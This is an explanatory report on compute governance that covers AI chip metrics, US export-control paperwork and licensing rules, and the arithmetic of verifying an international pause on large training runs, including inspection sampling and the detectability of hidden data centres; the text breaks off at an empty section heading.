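# Verifying Compute Governance: Tracking AI Chips and Enforcing a Pause on Large Training Runs

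## What export controls and a training pause each need to know about AI chips

Compute governance is the attempt to regulate artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on ("compute" means computing power). The US export-control regime, which has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, is the closest to a working example. A pause on large training runs, a more demanding use of the same idea, would bar everyone from training AI models above an agreed size for some period. Both depend on verification, meaning that one party can check what another does with its hardware instead of taking its word.

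### The hardware and its two jobs

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train and run AI models. It does thousands of multiplications and additions at once, while an ordinary processor works through a program a few steps at a time. This suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. AI chips are usually compared with the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

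A server is a computer that holds several of these chips, commonly eight in the H100's generation, along with ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Operators stack servers in racks and join them with fast cables into a cluster, so that thousands of chips can work on one problem. A data centre is the building that houses the servers and provides their power and cooling. It may contain several clusters that the owner rents to different customers. Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell platform weighs nearly two tons, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need up to 7 megawatts, not counting cooling.

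An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. In training, the developer sets the weights by giving the model examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired output, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model, with its weights fixed, to produce output such as the answer to a chatbot user's question. A large training run uses thousands of closely connected chips on a single job, while inference usually splits into many small, mostly independent jobs. But the same chips can do both, so a cluster that serves customers one week can train a model the next without any change in its size or location.

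### Why regulators look at chips

Nobody can yet examine AI models for danger well enough to convince a suspicious outsider. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not speak for the UN, the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls current techniques for reading a model's inner workings inadequate for this purpose. The Board is more hopeful about hardware, and thinks verifiers can establish, now or in the near future, how much computing power a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and inference.

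Its first argument for focusing on chips is that frontier developers need large numbers of them, because the computing power used to train the most advanced models roughly doubled every six months over a decade. Large installations are also hard to hide. Data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, but chips are physical objects that a state can withhold and whose number and speed inspectors can measure. Few firms supply them. According to the Board, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC to produce them.

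Chip manufacturing is concentrated today, but Chinese firms such as Huawei are building a separate supply chain. Training may also come to need fewer chips, because better methods achieve the same capability with less computation. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, expects this. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the company's proposed rules for AI developers, which would start from the amount of computing power and move later to tests of capability. A developer denied chips can also rent capacity in another country, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out. Chips are still the best available point of control, mainly because the alternatives are poor.

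### Three units of measurement

Counting chips one by one would mislead, because models differ so much in power. The US export rules therefore rate each chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the product is the same. Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's rating just by quoting its speed on shorter or longer numbers. If the product differs between bit lengths, the rules use the highest. The 989 trillion is the "dense" figure. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as large, which assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications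 because they involve zeros. The rules exclude that figure.

Analysts add up a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, counting one H100 as 1 and every other chip in proportion to its computing power. On 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.3, and the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15. A warehouse with a thousand of each therefore holds about 2,400 H100-equivalents, nearly all of them from the B200s. The unit is crude because it reflects only peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and so counts as 1, although it has much more memory and is faster at some work, especially inference.

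Both of those units describe what hardware could do. To describe how much work a training run actually took, researchers count FLOP, short for floating-point operations: single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. Anthropic's proposed rules, for instance, would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also pass a test of revenue or research spending, The Decoder reports. The link between chips and FLOP is a division:

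training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved)

A single H100 at full speed would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 29 days and 1,000 would take just under ten months. A verifier who knows how many chips a developer has can therefore work out the largest run the developer could have completed by a given date, without seeing its code.

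### Two aims, two sets of facts

Export controls keep chips from certain countries and users and leave everyone else free to buy them. The first US rules, in October 2022, targeted China. A year later, according to Reuters, the US extended them to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the limits, to countries in the Middle East, and to overseas companies with headquarters in China. A January 2025 rule would have required licences worldwide, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it, and firms in Singapore and elsewhere continued to buy AI chips without a licence until November 2026. The controls also allow some sales to China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD to Chinese companies, according to licensing data from the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

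A training pause limits one use of chips by everyone, including the states that run the verification. It applies to a chip in Shenzhen whether the chip was licensed or smuggled, whether it arrived before or after October 2022, and whether or not Huawei made it. It applies equally to a chip in Texas that has never crossed a border. A training pause allows inference, whereas a smuggled chip breaks the export rules even if it only answers customer-service questions.

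The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, illustrates the difference. Authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether it diverted chips to China, which would be illegal. Buying the same chips for data centres in Singapore was lawful and needed no licence, and Reuters notes that Chinese companies could rent computing power there to train models. Under export controls, legality depended on which country the chips were in, whereas a large training run would breach a pause in either country.

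Each aim thus puts its own version of four questions to the world's stock of chips.

| Question | Export controls | Training pause |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips? | Those that go to a restricted country or buyer | All of them, whoever made them |
| Where? | In a permitted country or not | At which site, so that someone can inspect it |
| Used by whom? | The end user and, since the November 2026 rule, some customers who rent from abroad | Anyone with access to enough chips for a large run |
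| For what? | A secondary matter, chiefly military and weapons uses | Training or something else, for as long as the pause lasts |

Verifying a pause requires knowing both how many AI chips exist and what they are computing. An inspector who finds 50,000 chips running inference cannot say that the pause is holding without knowing how many chips exist elsewhere, and even a perfect count would not show whether any of them are being used for training.

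The evidence also has to convince different people in each case. BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, needs evidence that satisfies American officials and courts, and it can do its work without giving foreigners access to American data centres. If a pause bound both the United States and China, each would have to convince the other that its own companies had stopped large training runs. Much of the evidence that works for export controls, such as confidential company filings or intelligence reports, would be of little use for this.

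### The idea of a pause in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding pause exists, but there are proposals for one, several of them from companies that would have to stop. In June, Anthropic floated "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development, loosely modeled on the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They were requesting the means to slow development, not a slowdown itself. A day after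 its release, the letter had 1,224 signatories and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress through outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democracies and, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation instead. The law could block training when a model's capabilities outran its safeguards, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic has meanwhile delayed the start of its next model's training from November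 to January. Amodei also wants the US to stop chip shipments to China and cut off Chinese remote access to data centres, so that American companies keep a lead and can take more care. Export controls would take the place of the Chinese agreement that a pause would need. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei's worry about authoritarian states developing powerful AI first seems to concern a pause by one side only, and asks whether he would want one that included all relevant parties. The objection is fair, because that worry would lose much of its force if each side could check the other. Amodei's other reasons for opposing a pause, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, would still stand.

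The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, are not negotiating a pause. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Congress may prove less hostile after Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders already have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). President Xi has said that AI should remain "always under human control" and has called for more laws, monitoring and early warning, but these statements do not endorse a halt. The state newspaper Global Times dismissed Amodei's September essay as a Cold War manual directed at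 China, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, but it was not yet operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

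## What a pause has to prove, and how small a run it can catch

A government that joins a pause promises that nobody on its territory is doing a large training run. Inspectors cannot observe this directly, because the promise covers every AI chip in the country, including any they don't know about. They have to split the promise into smaller claims they can test.

### Four claims to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at the American think tank RAND, start from declarations. Everyone who owns or uses a large number of AI chips reports them to the verifier, along with the work the chips did. The pause holds if four claims are true:

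1. The reports are accurate. A company that declares three months of chatbot service really did run a chatbot.
2. The reported work obeys the rules, which in a pause means that no declared training run exceeds the limit.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no undeclared data centres, and no scattered collections of undeclared chips, large enough for a forbidden run.

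Once inspectors can rely on the reports, checking the size of a declared run is mostly arithmetic. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Two run the model forward, and four work out how to adjust the weights. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The other three claims are harder to check, because the owner may be lying or hiding something.

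A government that wants to cheat will violate whichever claim inspectors are least able to check. If inspectors would catch a false report nine times out of ten but a hidden data centre only three times out of ten, the government would build the hidden data centre, and the whole system would have a three-in-ten chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues therefore rate a verification system by its weakest part. They add that a government could combine violations that are each too small to notice, for instance by doing half of a forbidden run on unreported time in a declared data centre and half at a hidden site. To guard against this, they propose a safety margin, with inspectors looking for violations half the size of the ones that matter.

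### How many chips a run needs

To know what to look for, inspectors have to translate a limit in FLOP into a number of chips. The formula for training time, rearranged, does this:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If it reaches 40 per cent of that peak in practice (its utilisation), it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. Dividing the total operations in a training run by that figure gives the number of H100s needed to finish the run in 90 days.

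| Training run | H100s for 90 days, 16-bit numbers | H100s for 90 days, 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 163 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 1,630 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 16,300 |

The 8-bit column assumes that the developer can do the whole run at the lower precision and still reach 40 per cent of the doubled peak speed. Both columns assume that the chips work around the clock and have fast connections to one another. The time available matters as much as these assumptions, since a developer who can wait a year needs only 80 H100s for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

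Baker and colleagues designed their system for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which by this arithmetic means runs of very roughly 10^25 FLOP or more. They think it may be practical to watch only for much larger operations, with hundreds of thousands of chips. Some proposals for a pause would require detecting much smaller runs.

### Where the proposals set the limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Article IV of the book's online draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training, the training a model receives after its first long phase of learning from text. Without this second limit,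 a developer could greatly improve a powerful existing model. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to an international inspectorate beforehand and include all the training code. Smaller runs would need no approval. The treaty allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, uses the same main limits. It explains that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, and it considers a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. The ban would start below the training compute of models that companies have already released, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). People could keep using these models but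 could not train new ones with that much compute. The numbers are less certain than they look, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* acknowledges that many of them are a best guess.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI. Four leave the limit open. The four that don't are by Scher and colleagues, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

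| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | H100s for a run at the ban, over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 325 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | 3,250 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 325,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 325,000 |

Miotti and colleagues also limit speed, to 10^19 operations per second, and Aguirre limits it to 10^20. If those figures refer to peak speed, they correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A developer would then need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP at the lower limit and about 290 days at the higher one. A speed limit therefore gives inspectors time to notice a forbidden run before it finishes.

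Miotti had earlier proposed, with Akash Wasil, a threshold of only 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 reaches in about a month. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists that figure alongside legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models above 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, required reports on models above 10^26. Neither bans training above its threshold, so they are weak precedents for where a pause should set its limit.

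### What inspections would cost

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed the foundational design for verifying training runs through the chips themselves. Software built into each chip copies the model weights in the chip's memory at random moments. It stores a hash of each copy, a short code that identifies it, where the chip's owner cannot alter it. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors later pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the records that account for them. Tests of those records, including repeating parts of the training, are meant to expose fakes, and a genuine record shows how large the run was. Authorities must also track chips from the factory, since otherwise an owner could train on chips that inspectors do not know about.

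Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If a fraction q of the owner's chips took part, and each of those carries a fingerprint, the chance that s randomly chosen chips all miss the run is (1 − q)^s. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors therefore need to examine

s = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

chips. For a 90 per cent chance of success, that comes to 230 chips if 1 per cent of the stock took part, and about 2,300 if only 0.1 per cent did. A run one-tenth the size takes ten times as many inspections to catch. Shavit's full formula also allows for chips that happened to save no copy during the run.

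Shavit calculates that about 60 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching an owner of 100,000 H100s within 30 days if the training run used 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 3,000 inspections a year, and a run the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP) would take about 24,000. These figures apply to runs that go on to twice the limit, because a copy of the model that a chip saved before the run passed the limit isn't evidence of a violation. The developer could have stopped there.

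Shavit also estimates that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Lowering the limit to 10^24 FLOP would require about 2,300. These numbers are manageable, but they hold only if inspectors know where every chip is and every chip keeps the fingerprints. Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features and that governments may be unable to find them. Anyone with enough of those chips can train without leaving fingerprints, however many inspectors there are.

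### The size at which enforcement breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten try to establish how large an operation could stay outside the system. They divide enforcement into keeping declared chips from doing forbidden work, bringing newly made chips under control, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They argue that controlling declared and new chips gets more expensive as the limit falls, but not impossible. Inspectors can deal with each chip individually, and as a last resort governments can switch off a data centre or halt production at the few factories that matter. The search for hidden chips, however, can fail when sites are small enough to look like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a measure stops working its enforcement breaking point.

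Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that secret sites can be detected above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if their owners make no effort to conceal them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that shows up in satellite images, whereas a site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container. They cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is actively hiding the chips. The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin because it comes from one analysis, in which a program that examined satellite images found all the data centres above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

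Even so, 10,000 H100s could far exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. They would reach it in three days, and in 90 days they could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, 30 times the limit. The operators of a secret site would also have no reason to stop after 90 days, and in a year they could reach 1.2 × 10^26. The smallest run that inspectors can rule out therefore depends on both how many chips a site has and how long it can stay hidden.

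Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips, partly because several modest sites could share one training run. Looking for suspicious buildings could not be the main way to enforce a ban with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Each data centre would account for what its chips did, hour by hour, until too few unexplained hours remained for a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments control all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. But a cheat who gets through that search can keep the hidden chips for as long as they work.

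### Why a fixed limit wears away

A limit in FLOP restricts what a model can do only indirectly, and it becomes less restrictive as better algorithms and training data reduce the computation needed for a given capability. How fast this happens is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement at 2- to 6-fold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho found estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) analyses models from 2023 to 2025 and arrives at 16- to 60-fold, depending on how the data are averaged, but predicts about 20-fold for the following year.

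The estimates differ so much because companies often keep their training compute secret and the tests of capability keep changing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and got estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, but the researchers consider this method quite unreliable. Even the difference between 3-fold and 10-fold matters greatly for a pause. The table shows how much compute it would take in two years to match a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today.

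| Improvement per year | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^23 | 81 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^23 | 36 |
| 10-fold | 10^22 | 3 |
| 20-fold | 2.5 × 10^21 | 1 |

If Ho's best guess is right, the compute needed to train such a model would fall to the draft treaty's reporting threshold in two years. One server with eight H100s could then train it in 37 days.

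All these rates come from years in which developers were training ever larger models, and a pause might lower them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer model designs and found that most of the gain came from two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. The gain also grew with the size of the run, so small runs would benefit less. Ho calculates that these results imply progress of only about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, but the experiments stopped at 10^18, so this is a very long extrapolation. Ho also credits much of the progress to better data, including text that stronger models generate for weaker ones to learn from. During a pause no stronger models would appear, but developers could still use the existing ones this way. Progress would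 probably slow, but negotiators could not count on it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, and another discovery like that could come with little warning.

Better chips also weaken a fixed FLOP limit, because a smaller site can reach it. About 140 of Nvidia's B200s do the work of 325 H100s. The world's total computing capacity is growing too, and rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*. If 1 per cent of that capacity always escapes the verifier, the amount that escapes grows at the same pace.

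Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say what counts as training. A model makes many attempts at a task, such as a programming problem, a scoring program rates them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing. A rule that counted only the weight adjustments would miss this part, but to include it, inspectors would have to distinguish attempts made for training from answers to customers, which is difficult on real hardware.

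OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A model may also perform better when it gets more computing time for each answer, which a limit on training doesn't restrict. Scher and Thiergart, who focus on pre-training, accept that agreements may later have to cover post-training and inference too.

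*Article VIII* of the draft treaty would slow the research itself by restricting work on more efficient training methods, on training spread over many sites or ordinary computers, and on faster chips. Scher and colleagues consider this unavoidable. They assume threefold progress a year, so the clusters that inspectors have to watch would shrink to a third of their size each year until home computers became dangerous. But a research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on training runs, because new ideas give inspectors nothing physical to find and many experiments need few chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, helped by the small number of people with the necessary skills, perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification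 to gain time for building defences, and limit chip production or costly experiments if more time is needed.

### A low limit or a high one

Lowering the limit delays when developers could legally train a dangerous model. Suppose such a model would take 10^26 FLOP today. Under a limit of 10^24, developers could not legally train it until better methods had cut the requirement a hundredfold. That would take about four years if methods improve 3-fold a year, and two years if they improve 10-fold.

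Catching smaller runs would take a hundred times as many inspections, by Shavit's arithmetic, and intrude far more on ordinary work. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. That is two servers, worth about $500,000, so the rule would apply to universities and mid-sized companies that have no prospect of building a frontier model. It would also leave a gap, because 16 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training in six months without being inspected. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take them five years.

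A limit of 10^26 FLOP would affect almost no one except the largest developers. A 90-day run of that size needs about 32,500 H100s, which satellites would probably find unless the owner tried to hide them. But if training methods become 10 times more efficient each year, 3,250 H100s could produce the same model a year later, and a site that small may well escape notice. A limit of 10^24 would stay effective for longer, but only if the inventory of chips were almost perfect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, and a 90-day run on just 325 unrecorded H100s would reach the limit.

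## How export controls record shipments and end users

The US Export Administration Regulations require sellers to document many of the AI chips that cross borders, including chips that never enter the United States. A chip made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan falls under the regulations because its production relies on US technology. National Law Review (2026) explains that the chip remains covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects these records to judge individual transactions, not to keep an inventory of chips.

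### One batch of servers

Suppose that in December 2026 a cloud company in Malaysia orders 125 servers, each with eight Nvidia H200s. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, and another Taiwanese company assembles the servers. The order can leave six kinds of record.

| Record | Who writes it | Who sees it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of the chip | Designer or exporter | Customers, and BIS when it receives an application | Usually nobody outside the company |
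| Licence application | Exporter | BIS and the departments that review it | Government reviewers |
| End-user statement | Customer | Exporter and BIS | Exporter, and sometimes BIS |
| Customs filing | Exporter or its freight company | US customs, the Census Bureau and BIS | Customs officers, for some cargo |
| Business records | Each company in the transaction | The company, and BIS on request | BIS, in an audit or investigation |
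| Report of a visit after delivery | US official | BIS | The visit is itself the check |

A chip's classification determines how much other paperwork its export generates. The US control list uses the number 3A090 for AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. A chip belongs in the strictest class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. This second test stops designers from avoiding the limit by splitting one large chip into several small ones. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, is clearly in the strictest class. Nvidia's H20, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a low density, fell just outside the controls, and Nvidia sold it in China without a licence until BIS intervened in April 2025. Exporters do these calculations themselves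 and can ask BIS for a ruling, but outsiders seldom measure the chip.

The seller then applies for a licence online, using the electronic version of Form BIS-748P. BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* lists extra questions for particular goods. The application names the purchaser, any intermediaries, the ultimate consignee (the company that receives the goods abroad) and the end user. It also gives the quantity, value and intended use. BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State, which can compare the names with intelligence. In the end-user statement, the customer promises where the servers will go and how they will be used. For many exports to China, the Chinese commerce ministry issues this statement, so US officials rely partly on assurances from the government whose military they want to keep the chips from.

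When goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight company files the shipment's details in the Automated Export System, including the consignee, the quantity and any licence number. BIS estimates in the Federal Register (2026) that filing takes three minutes, compared with about 30 for a licence application. The system doesn't cover goods shipped between other countries, so if the 125 servers go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, the seller needs a BIS licence but files nothing with US customs. Taiwan and Malaysia will have their own customs records, but BIS can use them only if the two governments share them.

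Companies must keep their contracts, invoices and correspondence for five years. For H100s delivered in late 2022, that duty expires in late 2027, when many of the chips will still work. A government that wanted to use sales records to reconstruct the stock of chips would have to collect the oldest records soon.

After delivery, an official from BIS or a US embassy may visit the data centre and compare the servers there with the paperwork. Most shipments get no visit, and in China a visit needs the commerce ministry's cooperation. A visit shows only that the servers were at the address that day. The owner could move them the following week, or use them for a forbidden training run without moving them. An older BIS rule on high-performance computers, in Part 743 of the regulations, offers a model for more systematic checks. It required exporters who sent certain machines to listed countries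 to file a report after each shipment, so officials knew which machines to look for.

### How the controls spread

The first rules on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data very quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but the same or nearly the same computing power, and sold them in China for about a year without needing licences. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the connection-speed test and adding one for performance density.

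For chips just below the new limits, which exporters would otherwise have no reason to mention, BIS introduced a notification that takes less work than a licence. The exporter tells BIS about a planned shipment to China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country and supplies the chip's total processing performance, its performance density and a data sheet or similar document, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Launches Process for New Chip Export Notification Requirement* (2023).

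The AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's January 2025 plan for worldwide licences, was the most ambitious rule but never came into operation. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes its three tiers of countries. The US and 18 close allies formed the top tier and faced few restrictions, while countries under arms embargoes formed the bottom tier and could expect to be refused licences. Most countries were in the middle tier, where each had a limit of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders didn't count towards the limit, and approved data centre operators could get more.

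To apply the limits, BIS would have had to keep a running total for each country, which would have been a big step towards an inventory, even if it covered only new exports. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Two days before then, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). The November 2026 rule formally removes it.

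A less conspicuous rule from the same month survived. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and the firms that package those chips. Both must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data centre chip unless they can establish otherwise. One way is to show that its designer is "approved", meaning BIS has listed the company, or "authorised", which depends mainly on where the designer and its parent company are located. The foundry must vet authorised designers and report on them to BIS. Alternatively, the foundry or an approved packager can attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

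The November 2026 rule largely withdraws this second route for designers in China and many other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Designers elsewhere have a little longer, because BIS (2026) moved the application deadline to 31 December 2026 and may treat applicants as authorised for 180 days after that.

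These reports would be valuable to a verifier because they start at the factory. They also help BIS spot front companies that order chips for someone else. However, they identify who designed a chip, and its eventual owner may be a different company in another country.

### What an exporter must show to send H200s to China

BIS asks exporters the most questions about chips it is willing to let into China. Until January 2026, it presumed it would refuse licences for these chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in the Federal Register, it now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The exporter must meet conditions on supply, testing, customers and remote use.

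Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States since the chip's launch. BIS measures both amounts in TPP, but counting units gives the same answer because the chips are the same model. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to US customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China. The exporter must also show that the sale won't delay any US order for its advanced chips and won't use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US customers.

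Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. It may test a representative sample it selects itself. The laboratory must be headquartered in the US, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the deal. No company from an arms-embargoed country or Macau may control it. The application gives the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, connection speed and peak power consumption, and explains any change in these figures since the chip's launch.

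The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles, and that no prohibited party is involved. It also describes the physical security at the customer's site and how the customer screens its own users. If the customer rents out computing power, the exporter must list intended remote users who are in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The exporter must also verify that the customer will not give prohibited parties remote access to the chips or to algorithms trained on them. The customer may not pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without permission from BIS.

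These last conditions come closer than any other part of the licensing system to covering what a chip computes, but they still concern identities more than workloads. BIS can learn from a licence application that a particular Chinese company will rent the chips, but may learn nothing about whether the company trains a model with 10^23 or 10^26 FLOP. Most of the information also comes from the exporter or its customer. The laboratory is the only independent party that must examine anything, and its work ends before the chips leave the US. BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, which may be feasible because it expected only about 100 additional applications a year.

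The policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments to China from third countries. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the US to reach China. The US government simultaneously raised tariffs on chips of the same performance, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). As a result, a legal shipment of H200s to Shanghai leaves far more evidence in US files than a direct shipment from Taiwan to Germany.

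### Chinese subsidiaries and the five new countries

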